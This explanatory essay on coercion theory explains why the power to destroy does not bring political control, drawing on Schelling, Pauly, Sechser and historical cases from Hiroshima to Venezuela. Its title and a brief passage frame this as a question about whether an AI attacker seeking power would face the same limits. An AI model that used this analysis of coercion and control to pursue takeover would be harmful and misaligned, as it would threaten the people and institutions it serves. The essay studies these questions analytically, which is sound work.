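# Why destructive power does not by itself give political control, and whether an AI attacker would be bound by the same limits

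## Destroying, coercing and ruling

Coercion theory is the branch of social science that studies how people and states use threats of harm to influence what others do. The historian Tami Davis Biddle, in *Coercion Theory* (2020), traces its modern form to the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), published when debates over nuclear strategy dominated the field. The theory bears on the old question of why the power to destroy a city does not bring the power to run it. An attacker with enough weapons can flatten the buildings and kill the inhabitants whatever they decide to do. But weapons cannot run the city, which needs people to keep the water clean, collect the taxes and staff the police stations, and needs most residents to follow the rules on most days.

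During the Cold War, Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his book, everyone took for granted that the United States could destroy much of Russia. But he thought it virtually out of the question that the United States could conquer Russia and use its economy, except by threatening disaster to make Russians comply. He thought this difference between destroying and controlling a country existed before nuclear weapons. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and he judged that the United States could probably have killed the whole population without nuclear weapons, given time and persistence. Nuclear weapons changed the speed and order of events. Armies had usually needed to win before they could do their worst to the enemy's people, which gave the enemy a chance to surrender first. A state that fights an all-out nuclear war may destroy the enemy nation in the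 process of disarming it, leaving no country to spare in return for surrender.

### A robber, a wallet and a safe

Suppose a man with a gun robs a shop. The gun gives him destructive capacity, which is the ability to kill people or ruin things. He can take the wallet from the owner's pocket by brute force, because the owner doesn't have to choose anything for that to work. But only the owner knows the combination to the safe, so to open it the robber has to use coercion, which means getting someone to choose what the coercer wants by threatening a harm that the choice would avoid.

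If the robber warns the owner not to reach for the alarm, he is using deterrence, which is coercion meant to keep a target from starting something. If he threatens to shoot unless the owner opens the safe, he is using compellence, which is meant to make a target do something or stop something it is already doing. The owner has little reason to comply unless he believes that the robber will then leave him alone. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly calls this stated or implied promise coercive assurance, and counts it as part of every coercive threat, along with the demand and the threatened punishment.

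If the robber shot the owner, he could take the wallet but would not learn the combination. Schelling describes the same problem in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, using a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The captive keeps quiet, and the mate laughs, because the captive knows he can't tell them anything if they cut his throat. The captain puts the knife away and tries something else. The shop robber might also be able to use brute force on the safe, by cutting it open, if he had the right tools and a free night. Whether he needs the owner depends on what he wants and what he can do without him.

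### Taking and making someone give

Schelling distinguishes between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force depends on which side is stronger, not on what the victim wants, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion works only on somebody who has something to lose. The coercer has to know what the victim values, and the victim has to know which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it. A driver can bully other drivers at a crossing by threatening a collision, but the threat has no effect on a car with nobody in it.

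Brute force succeeds when it is used, whereas a threat succeeds best when the coercer never has to carry it out. Inflicting pain gains the coercer nothing directly; it changes what people do only because they want to avoid more of it. Coercion also requires a possible bargain. Schelling saw room for one where the coercer cares little about the victim's pain compared with what the victim can do for him, and where the victim would rather do it than suffer the pain. Two enemies who each wanted only the other's suffering would have no bargain to make and would go on hurting each other.

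Brute force and coercion can look alike from the outside. Schelling's example is the American campaigns against the Comanches. Soldiers who hunted them down to exterminate them used brute force, while soldiers who raided their villages to make the survivors behave used coercion, though the dead might have looked much the same. The distinction also depends on whether one considers individuals or their government. To Londoners in 1940, German bombs were pure violence, which might frighten them into fleeing. Churchill's government was not going to be swayed by a few casualties, but the same bombs caused late trains and absent workers.

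For ruling, the most important limit of brute force is that it cannot make people cooperate. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," Schelling wrote, and he thought this left little beyond physical exclusion, expulsion and extermination. A police officer can knock a man out, but to walk him to jail the officer needs the man to use his own legs, which is why some arrest holds hurt only as long as the prisoner resists.

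Philosophers often use "coercion" more broadly than Schelling does, to include direct force. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* separates physical coercion, in which the victim is only acted upon, from volitional coercion, in which the victim must act, as when a robber demands "Your money or your life". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the mainstream view before 1969 covered direct force as well as threats, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas even took imprisonment as the paradigm case. In Schelling's terms, a prison uses brute force when it merely keeps a criminal off the streets, and coercion only when the prospect of prison keeps people from committing crimes. The disagreement is over the word, since both sides recognise that some results need the victim to act and others do not.

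### Why making someone act is harder than stopping them

A would-be ruler has to deter people from rebelling and also compel them to do things, such as pay taxes and run power stations. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. To deter, the coercer can make a threat and wait, since the opponent has to make the next move. To compel, he often has to start hurting the target and continue until the target acts, so he needs a form of pressure that he can sustain and stop. He also has to set a deadline and say how much he wants. As Schelling pointed out, "do nothing" is a simple order, whereas "cooperate" leaves open how much cooperation is enough.

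Superior strength does not remove these difficulties. Pauly cites research in which the stronger side succeeded in compelling its opponent only 36 percent of the time, and counts of American threats that put their success rate between 18 and 31 percent, depending on the method. These figures probably miss some successes, because unspoken threats leave little trace. Even so, they suggest that the power to punish does not automatically produce obedience. Biddle's explanation is that coercion depends on the enemy's cooperation, however unfriendly, because the enemy still decides whether to comply.

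### From a single threat to rule

The shop robber needs the owner's help for perhaps a minute. *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), uses a similar robbery to ask what must be added to a threat before it resembles a legal system. A gunman orders a bank clerk to hand over the money, but he has no power over the clerk once he leaves. Laws keep applying to whole classes of people, mostly without an official present, because no society could support enough officials to instruct every member separately. Hart therefore added to the gunman's threat a lasting general belief that disobedience will be punished, and a habit of obedience among most of those affected. He also suggested that people might hold this belief only if a considerable number of them obeyed willingly and helped to punish the rest. If he was right, a ruler's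 ability to threaten a population depends on the cooperation of part of that population.

Political control is the ability to get a population and its institutions to act as the controller wants, repeatedly and over time. A robber who wanted a shop's takings every week for ten years, with the shelves full and the customers still coming, would want something close to this. *Political Control* (Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent, 2022), a review of research on how governments secure obedience, instead uses the term for the tactics of leaders and treats the ability to carry out decisions separately, as "state capacity". Under either definition, the controller wants people to pay their taxes, obey the law and keep the peace. Hassan and colleagues allow that this compliance may be unthinking, half-willing or forced, and note that even the most brutal states do not rely on violent repression alone.

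Biddle argues that a strong enough army can remove a government, install another and control what follows without seeking the defeated regime's cooperation. But she adds that the victor then becomes responsible for security, justice and feeding the population until a new administration works, which she calls an immense and unavoidably expensive task. Schelling argued that even total victory offers at best a chance to use violence against the enemy population unopposed, and that the victor still has to turn that chance into something he wants.

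In Venezuela, the United States recently seized the president and coerced his government but did not govern the country itself. In January 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, an act of brute force, and President Donald Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela. In practice this meant compellence. *A clearer picture is emerging of what Trump meant* (Liptak, Holmes and Hansler, CNN, 2026) reported that Washington was relying on a fleet offshore and a blockade of oil tankers to make whoever was in charge do what it wanted. The United States had had no official presence in the country since 2019, and it turned to Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, whom Trump threatened with a worse fate than Maduro's if she did not do "what's right". An analyst quoted in *Questions mount as US looks to interim Venezuela leader after Maduro capture* (Semafor, 2026)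 doubted that a repackaged version of the old power structure could bring stability. Six months later Rodríguez was still acting president, with her mandate about to run out, and *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (MercoPress, 2026) described an earthquake that had killed more than 2,500 people as her government's biggest test of competence. Washington never tried to administer Venezuela itself, so the case cannot show whether it could have, but it does illustrate how quickly a plan to run a country became an effort to coerce its existing government.

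### The argument in five premises

The reasoning that connects these distinctions has five premises.

1. Destruction by itself only removes things.
2. Political control consists in other people's actions.
3. An attacker who wants political control therefore needs people to comply.
4. A target has reason to comply only if it expects less harm from complying than from refusing, so it has to believe the attacker's promise of restraint.
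5. Control that lasts needs the continuing cooperation of many people.

If all five hold, destructive capacity does not by itself give political control. The attacker can still be dangerous, just as a robber who cannot open the safe can still kill the owner. The five also do not settle how much destructive capacity helps an attacker who has everything else needed to rule.

One objection is that destruction does change how people behave. Schelling himself held that the political target of the Hiroshima bomb was "the survivors in Tokyo", rather than the city's dead or its factories. But the bomb influenced those survivors through what they expected to happen next. That is coercion, so it falls under the fourth premise, about believable restraint.

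The third premise, that the attacker needs compliance, needs more support than the two statements before it provide. An attacker can seize, confine and expel people as well as destroy, and Schelling's limit on brute force is needed to rule out those methods as ways of getting people to work or govern. A ruler can also pay officials or win them over without threatening anybody. He then does not need compliance in the strict sense of obedience to a threat, but he still needs their cooperation, which he gets through payment or persuasion rather than through his weapons.

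The premise about lasting control is the most openly empirical of the five, and the vaguest. How many people have to cooperate, and how willingly, may differ a good deal between a garrison that collects tribute once a year and a government that runs hospitals. Hart thought there was no definite answer to how many people must obey, or for how long, just as there is none to how few hairs make a man bald.

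The claim that political control consists in other people's actions is close to a definition, but it constrains only an attacker whose aims require something that only living people can provide. Schelling's own exceptions to the need for collaboration show that some aims do not. Settlers who want land but have no use for its inhabitants may be content to expel or kill them, and an AI system with machines to do its work might also want nothing from people.

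## What a threat can obtain only if the target complies

Brute force can expel and exterminate, and a longer list by Schelling, which Biddle quotes, adds occupying land and disarming an enemy. But most goals attackers pursue also depend, at least a little, on somebody building something, revealing something or giving an order.

### What an attacker can take and what others must give

Seven common goals divide roughly as follows.

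| Goal | What force alone can get | What somebody else has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The land, once its defenders are beaten or gone | Sign it over, or go on living and working there |
| Money | Cash, gold and goods that soldiers can carry off | Pay taxes, instalments or bank transfers |
| A policy | At most, a block on whatever the old policy needed | Issue the new orders and follow them |
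| Secret knowledge | Papers and machines that contain it | Tell what is only in their heads |
| Skilled work | Whatever the workers have already finished | Do the work, and do it properly |
| Weapons | Those the attacker can find and reach | Reveal and hand over the rest |
| A change of government | The removal or death of the present rulers | Take office, and obey those who do |

Land is the easiest of these to take without the target's compliance, although compliance would spare the attacker a war. Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how the Soviet Union demanded bases and border changes from Finland in the autumn of 1939 to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Finland refused. The Soviet Union invaded, and after more than three months of fighting Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first asked for. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war. In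 1990 Saddam Hussein refused an American demand to leave Kuwait, and early the next year American forces and their allies drove his army out in six weeks of combat.

An attacker can also seize something first and make threats afterwards. It then only has to deter the old owner from taking the thing back, and the owner complies by doing nothing. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and warning each other off. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) treats such seizures as deterrence because the other side is only asked not to act. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a book review from the Arms Control Association, describes a nuclear version of this, in which a state occupies part of a neighbour, as Russia did in Ukraine, and the victim holds back for fear of escalation. So the premise that an attacker needs compliance is weak where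 the attacker only wants land.

An attacker may need the target's compliance to eliminate some weapons but not others. An air force can destroy a missile it can see, but it may need the owner's help to find a hidden one. The first premise, that destruction by itself only removes things, still applies, but removal may be exactly what the attacker wants. Disarming a rival can also make it easier to take other things.

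Knowledge and skilled work are much harder to take. A prisoner under threat may lie, and an attacker who can't check his answer learns nothing reliable. With skilled work, the attacker also needs someone who can tell good work from careless work. It could bring in or hire its own specialists and no longer need the target's compliance, but it would still need the specialists' cooperation.

A new policy or government consists almost entirely of what people do. Sechser's examples of policy demands include lower tariffs, different treatment of an ethnic group and the admission of weapons inspectors. An invader could dismiss the minister responsible and sign the new tariff himself, but it would take effect only if customs officers charged it.

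### What the target needs in order to comply

A frightened target that is willing to give in may still fail to do so if it doesn't know what the coercer wants. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy*, a statistical and historical study, found that vague American demands lowered the chance of success, and suggested that some targets may have defied the United States simply because they misunderstood its demands.

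In October 1969, President Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping that the Soviet Union would press its ally North Vietnam to settle the Vietnam War. He kept the alert limited to hide it from the American public. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, judge that this made it look like a bluff. Nixon also failed to connect the alert clearly to his demand, so the Soviet leaders had to guess what it was for and could hardly have complied even if it had frightened them.

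Somebody on the target's side also needs the authority to concede. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, President Harry Truman warned Japan that more atomic bombs would follow unless it surrendered. Downes and Glaser count this as a successful threat, though not as the only reason for the surrender; the Soviet Union had also just entered the war against Japan. Japan's leaders were deadlocked until Emperor Hirohito decided to surrender. Some army officers then tried to seize the palace and stop the broadcast of his decision, and the government sent members of the imperial family to overseas commands to make sure the forces there obeyed. Killing the emperor and his cabinet would have removed the people best placed to stop the fighting.

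Finally, the target needs the means to do what it has agreed to. A bankrupt government cannot pay a large indemnity, however much it fears the coercer, and a government cannot disarm a militia it does not control. After militants attacked India's parliament in 2001, India moved missiles towards the border and demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men and end its support for cross-border terrorism. Downes and Glaser record that Pakistan complied minimally in the short term and that the coercion failed in the longer term. A coercer in India's position may find it hard to tell whether the target is unable or unwilling to do more, and the target has a reason to say it is unable.

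### An attack without a demand

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The movement made no demand and denied responsibility, so the government could not have complied even if it had been willing to.

The usual explanation is that Asahara expected a police raid and wanted to disrupt it. If so, the attack was closer to brute force than to coercion, because he was trying to disable the police. It failed, and the police raided the movement's premises two days later and arrested Asahara in May.

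Aum wanted political power. In 1990 it put up 25 candidates for parliament, all of whom lost, and by 1994 it had organised itself into government-style "ministries". Its leader, Asahara, also prophesied an apocalyptic war that his followers would survive. But he had no plan for how killing commuters would get Japanese officials to take orders from him.

Aum was capable of mass violence but had no way to use it to make anyone obey. The case is weaker evidence about whether Aum could have obtained something limited, such as an end to the police investigation, because it never made such a demand. Terrorist groups that do state their demands often fail too.

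### How often compellent threats succeed

States usually say what they want, and several researchers have counted how often they get it. Pauly cites success rates of 18 to 36 percent, drawn from four studies of rather different things.

The 18 percent comes from *Force Without War*, a 1978 book by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan. Michael O'Hanlon, introducing its successor at a Brookings (2020) event, described it as a study of Cold War cases in which the United States had threatened force or signalled that it might use it. The 29 percent comes from the 1994 edition of George and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, a collection of case studies that includes the American confrontations with Libya and with Iraq over Kuwait. The 31 percent comes from Robert Art's concluding chapter in a 2003 volume he edited with Cronin. By then, the United States had tried coercive diplomacy at least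 eight times since the end of the Cold War. With samples this small, a single judgement matters a good deal, since changing one of eight cases from failure to success raises the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

The 36 percent figure is better supported. It comes from Sechser's collection of 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. He included a case only if one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and backed the demand with a threat of military force. He excluded wartime threats, threats against rebels and terrorists, and demands to recognise something the threatening state had already seized.

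Sechser counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met the main substance of the demand. Threats succeeded in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41 percent. Coercers that spent more on their military than the target did succeeded in 59 of 163 cases (36 percent, the figure Pauly gives), while those that spent less succeeded in 28 of 47 (60 percent).

This way of counting makes failure look more common than some other definitions would. Sechser's rates count a target that met half of the demands as a failure, whereas Pauly treats partial concessions as successes in his own theory. Kuwait also counts as a failure, because Saddam Hussein refused to leave. Sechser recorded separately whether the coercer then got its way by force. He did not credit American threats with Iran's release of its American hostages in 1981, because the threats had faded by then. The 36 percent is the rate at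 which stronger states got full compliance, and they got what they wanted more often than that.

Sechser's data also give some support to the belief that compellence is harder than deterrence. He compared the 41 percent success rate he found for compellent threats with rates of 59 and 50 percent from two studies of deterrent threats made on behalf of other states. He called the conclusion tentative because states may choose to make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

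### Why the rates are hard to read

The same problem affects the success rates, because states do not issue threats at random. Suppose a powerful state wants something from a hundred neighbours. Seventy agree as soon as its ambassador raises the matter. The other thirty refuse, the state threatens them openly, and ten of them give in. A researcher who counts only open threats will find a success rate of 33 percent, although the state got what it wanted from eighty of the hundred. If a threat were so overwhelming that nobody dared to resist, the researcher might find no crisis to count.

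The bias can also run the other way. A state that expects a refusal may not make the threat, so the record omits a threat that would probably have failed. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that the long dispute over how often deterrent threats work arose because the standard theory did not account for how states select themselves into disputes.

Strength may also change what a coercer asks for. In the simple model in Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the coercer demands a share of something the target owns. If the target refuses, they fight a war in which the winner takes everything and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. Suppose the coercer has a 70 percent chance of winning a war over a province, and the target's losses from the fighting would equal 10 percent of the province's value. War would leave the target with 30 percent on average, minus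 the 10 percent in losses, so it should be willing to give up as much as 80 percent to avoid fighting. But the coercer does not know how large the target's losses would be. If it guesses 20 percent, it will demand 90 percent of the province, and the target will fight.

A coercer has to weigh a larger gain against this risk. Sechser concluded that greater military power emboldens coercers to make riskier demands, so powerful states may be no more likely, and perhaps less likely, to win without a fight. Stalin thought Finland would not dare to resist and barely reduced his demands. If many strong states behave as he did, the gap between 36 and 60 percent reflects what they demanded rather than any advantage of weakness itself.

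Together, the counts show that weaker states often refuse stronger ones. But we can't infer from them how often a target would refuse an attacker far stronger than any in the data, or why each target refused. A target may refuse even a threat it fully believes if it expects to suffer whatever it does.

### The American atomic monopoly

Between August 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but this monopoly did not by itself bring Soviet compliance. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, had hoped the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more flexible. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister,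 Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference broke up without agreement.

The United States may have gained something from its threats. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946, and Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. But historians have found no record of one, and Iran had also offered the Soviet Union an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament later refused to approve. During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. The Soviet Union did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949. Downes and Glaser classify the American signals over Berlin as deterrence. The airlift had also made the blockade useless, so the bombers may have had little to do with the Soviet decision to lift it.

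One explanation for this thin record is that the United States had few bombs. It had nine in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and the bombers it sent to Britain could not carry them. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed more than twenty million of its people, and its army in Europe was much larger than the American one. Stalin told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. He had good reason to say this whether or not he believed it.

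Another explanation is that the United States never really tried to compel the Soviet Union with nuclear threats. It did not threaten to destroy Moscow unless Stalin left Poland, for example. Downes and Glaser found no American nuclear threat meant to compel the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American leaders also had limited aims. They wanted to stop Soviet power from spreading and had little desire to start another world war to push it back.

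The lack of threats and the limited aims, which go together, probably explain why the United States gained so little from its nuclear monopoly better than the number of bombs does. By 1949 it had well over a hundred, and it still issued no ultimatum. The monopoly is good evidence that a rival will not give way merely because the other side has a terrible weapon, but we can learn little from it about what a ruthless government with a large arsenal and a specific demand could have extracted. Even a government willing to destroy Soviet cities could not have held free elections in Warsaw without the help of a great many people there.

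### Whether nuclear weapons help at all

Sechser counted 33 threats that nuclear states made against states without nuclear weapons in the decades that followed. Only 6 of them, or 18 percent, fully succeeded, compared with 46 percent of all other threats. Only one of the six, a Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956, could plausibly have hinted at nuclear use.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, tested the question more thoroughly and concluded that nuclear states' compellent threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. They argued that a threat works best if the coercer could seize the disputed thing anyway, or if carrying out the threat would do the coercer little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well, because they can destroy a province but not occupy it, and a state that used them over a minor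 dispute would do itself serious harm.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same journal issue, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Kroenig examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons won more often. He argued that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reported that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

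Each side attacked the other's evidence. In an online debate, Kroenig argued that something must be wrong with data in which military weakness appeared to help coercers. A commenter suggested that weak states might make threats only when the odds favoured them, and Kroenig replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own tests had ruled out selection as the cause. Higgins reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the link between superiority and victory disappeared under other reasonable choices about coding and statistical models.

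The two studies also measured different outcomes. A state can win a crisis by getting what it demands or by refusing another state's demand. Downes and Glaser point out that Kroenig's crises include deterrent threats and cases with no threat. A larger arsenal might help a state keep what it has without helping it gain anything new, in which case both findings could be partly right.

Downes and Glaser's more serious objection is that neither data set provides much evidence about nuclear threats, because most of the cases did not involve one. They found that only six of 50 compellent threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data included a nuclear threat. They then searched for nuclear threats directly and found ten since 1945, three of which they count as successes: Japan's surrender, the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba, and China's return to border talks with the Soviet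 Union in 1969. Even these are open to dispute. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines the Cuban and Chinese crises, among others, and rejects the claim that they prove nuclear superiority has coercive value.

Ten threats are too few for a reliable rate, but Downes and Glaser's explanation of them matters for any new kind of attacker. In most crises the target already knows what weapons the other side has. Targets that fear those weapons enough give way early, so the ones that remain are unusually determined. But if the weapon or the threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to back out beforehand, and a large advantage in destructive power should make it more likely to comply. Japan, for example, did not know about the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. An attacker with an unfamiliar weapon might therefore do better than the historical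 averages suggest, provided it asks for something the target can still give.

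## Why a threat needs a believable promise of restraint

For a threat to work, a target that can meet the demand must also believe that the attacker will hold back if it does. In Schelling's example, a man with a gun says, "One more step and I shoot." The warning can stop someone only if that person also takes it to mean "And if you stop I won't."

A target has to judge how likely the coercer is to punish it for resisting and how likely the coercer is to hold back if it complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that researchers have mostly studied the threat and neglected the promise. It traces this neglect to the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other and neither seemed likely to attack an opponent that left it alone. Governments seem to neglect promises too. Pauly counted the threats and coercive assurances in American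 National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 and found about thirteen times as many threats on average.

A promise of restraint is easier to believe in deterrence than in compellence. A coercer that wants its opponent to stay put is usually holding back already, so it only has to continue. But Schelling pointed out that an opponent who obeys an order to move back a mile also has to trust that the coercer won't then try for a second mile, which is much harder for the coercer to show in advance.

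### A rule for deciding whether to comply

A simple rule can illustrate the target's choice. Let V be the value the target places on what the coercer demands, and H the harm the coercer threatens. Let t be the chance that the target suffers this harm if it defies the coercer, and u the chance if it complies.

A target that defies keeps what the coercer wanted and expects to lose t × H. A target that complies gives up V and still expects to lose u × H. Complying is better when V + u × H is less than t × H, which is the same as saying:

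**(t − u) × H > V**

The coercer's influence depends on the gap between t and u, because this gap is how much safer the target becomes by complying. The table compares two coercers who make the same demand and threaten the same harm, with V = 30 and H = 100. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weaker coercer | Stronger coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after defiance (t) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance of harm after compliance (u) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
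| Expected loss from defying | 80 | 95 |
| Expected loss from complying | 30 + 10 = 40 | 30 + 70 = 100 |
| (t − u) × H | 70 | 25 |
| Better choice for the target | Comply | Defy |

The stronger coercer's threat is more believable, but its promise is so much weaker that the target does better by refusing.

China's entry into the Korean War may be a real case of this kind. American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, while the United States was trying to keep China out of the war. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues quote, argued that the crossing convinced Mao Zedong that war with the United States was inevitable, and that Mao then dismissed American promises of restraint. If Christensen is right, Mao recognized American strength but thought that staying out of the war would not protect him from it.

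The rule treats the target as a single decision-maker who knows all four numbers and cares only about average losses. Real governments have to guess the numbers and argue about them, and they may resist out of anger or pride.

### How far a bigger threat can make up for a weak promise

A coercer whose promise of restraint is hard to believe can still succeed by threatening something worse. The stronger coercer in the table leaves a gap of 0.25 between t and u, so it could get something worth 30 by threatening any harm greater than 120. If it threatened a harm of 10,000, the target should comply even if doing so made that harm only half a percentage point less likely. This is why people hand their wallets to robbers they don't trust. Pauly agrees that targets will accept a bigger risk of being hurt despite complying to avoid a more severe punishment, though he holds that some assurance is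 always necessary.

No threat is big enough to make the target comply once u equals t, because harm is then equally likely whether it complies or defies. Suppose both are 0.95 and H is 100. The target expects to lose 95 by defying and 125 by complying. If the coercer makes the threat ten times worse, these losses become 950 and 980, so complying still leaves the target 30 worse off. Pauly illustrates this with the fool in *King Lear*, who complains of being whipped for speaking the truth, for lying and sometimes for keeping quiet, and so says what he likes. If complying made the harm more likely, for example because the target had to hand over the weapons that protect it, a bigger threat would give it more reason to refuse.

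A threat can work even if the coercer does some harm to targets that comply. A conqueror who robs every town but burns only those that resist gives people a reason to open their gates. The rule would then need separate values for the harm after defiance and the harm after compliance, and people would still have to believe that the coercer treats the two kinds of town differently.

So the fourth premise holds, but an attacker may need very little trust if its threat is terrible enough and its demand is small. Lasting control is a much larger demand than a wallet. People who must obey for years give up a great deal, so V is large, and they can reconsider whenever they see what happened to others who obeyed. Each time the attacker hurts people who obeyed, everyone else has reason to raise their estimate of u.

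### What a coercive assurance is not

Politicians and researchers use "assurance" for several kinds of promise. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly (2025) distinguishes coercive assurance from reassurance of an ally ("I will defend you") and reassurance of an adversary ("I mean you no harm"). A coercer cannot sincerely say it means no harm, because it is threatening harm. It has to convince the target that it will carry out the threat if the target refuses its demands but not if the target complies.

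A coercive assurance also differs from a bribe, because it makes complying safer rather than adding a reward. In 2019 the Trump administration offered North Korea aid, investment and relief from some sanctions if it gave up its nuclear weapons. The aid would have been a reward, but Pauly counts the sanctions relief as assurance because it would have ended a punishment. If the target expects the same harm whether or not it complies, a bribe will persuade it only if the bribe is worth more to it than what the coercer wants, in which case the coercer is buying what it wants rather than coercing the target.

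The form of the punishment affects how easily the coercer can keep a promise of restraint. A state that has threatened an air strike can keep its promise by doing nothing, but one that has already imposed sanctions has to lift them, which may require new laws and the consent of people who oppose the deal.

Sometimes the concession itself shifts the balance of power. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it lost its border fortifications, which left it less able to resist further demands. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off: commitment problems, in which states can't trust each other to keep a deal, and private information about their strength and determination, which they have reasons to misrepresent. Fearon described three kinds of commitment problem, and Powell (2006)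 argued that the same mechanism underlies all three. Cebul and colleagues summarise this tradition as holding that a deal is unenforceable when it would cause a large shift in power, because the side that gains strength can then demand better terms.

A target can also have reason to doubt the coercer's promise when the concession leaves the balance of power unchanged, because the coercer may already be so strong that nothing stops it from attacking anyway. Cebul and colleagues therefore treat shifts in power as an especially stark example of a more general problem with assurances. Pauly instead calls coercive assurance one type of commitment problem, but he distinguishes the fear of being punished right after complying from the fear of being weaker in later disputes. A government that expects to be bombed next week even if it complies has little reason to worry about its bargaining position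 in ten years.

Finally, a target may trust the coercer completely and still refuse because the demand is too large. A ruler told to give up power may value his position more than anything the coercer threatens to destroy. In the rule, V is then too high, whereas a weak promise makes u too high. A coercer can solve the first problem by asking for less, but a smaller demand does little to persuade a target that expects to be attacked even if it complies. The two problems are hard to tell apart in practice, since a demand to disarm can look like preparation for an invasion.

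### Why a coercer might punish a target that complied

*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable make its promise of restraint less believable. If a state moves an army to its neighbour's border, for example, it shows that it is serious, but the army would also be well placed to invade after the neighbour had given in. There is a good argument that the promise should usually be believable anyway, because punishing people uses up resources and a coercer that has got what it wanted should be glad to stop. Pauly attributes this assumption to the standard bargaining model of war and thinks it is mistaken.

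The simplest reason to doubt the coercer is that it may be lying. Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after its government had decided on war. A coercer may also want to weaken an enemy further once it has conceded, or to make an example of it. In 1975, Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* and its crew of forty. Even after the United States had secured the crew's release, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called for air strikes to discourage other governments from taking hostages. The strikes might have done that, but they would also have suggested that releasing hostages does not prevent an attack.

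Even a sincere coercer may leave its target no way out if it attaches the same punishment to several demands. Schelling noticed that his children defied his anger when they could see that he was "mad already". In the 1970s and 1980s, other governments pressed South Africa both to give up its nuclear weapons programme and to end apartheid. According to Pauly, its leaders concluded that concessions on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions over apartheid. This problem is probably common, because states mostly threaten rivals with whom they have several quarrels.

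The coercer's allies may punish the target even if it complies. In 1757 the British garrison of Fort William Henry, in the colony of New York, surrendered to the French general Montcalm on agreed terms. Montcalm's Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles to fight, with plunder as their only pay, and felt that the terms cheated them of it. They attacked the departing British, causing dozens of casualties. Pauly cites this as a case where the French lost control of their allies, rather than one where they planned to break their word.

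The same thing can happen within a single government. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions imposed on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election. The law made it harder for a president to abandon the sanctions, but also harder to promise Russia that they would end. Coercers often recruit allies and legislators to make a threat more severe, and each may later have some say over whether the punishment stops.

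The coercer may also change its mind because of what it learns from the concession. A government that admits to a secret weapons programme may convince its enemies that it is hiding others. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this the "cheater's dilemma". Pauly compares it to an interrogation, in which a careful suspect admits only what the investigators already know. Even a coercer that sincerely promises to stop can't be sure how it will react to what it later learns.

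Pauly explains why a coercer may have reasons to punish a target that complied, or may be unable to prevent the punishment, but not how often this happens. Targets that expect to be hurt anyway tend to refuse, so we never find out whether the coercer would have kept its promise to them. Pauly therefore expects broken promises to be rare in the historical record even if the fear of them is common.

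### Goliath's curse

Even if the coercer withholds the threatened punishment, it may come back with another demand. Let F be the cost of the further demands that the target expects to face because it complied. It should then comply only when:

**(t − u) × H > V + F**

The weaker coercer in the table succeeded because 70 is greater than 30. But if the target thinks that giving in would create a 50 percent chance of another demand worth 90, then F is 45. The target should now refuse, because 70 is less than 30 plus 45, which is 75.

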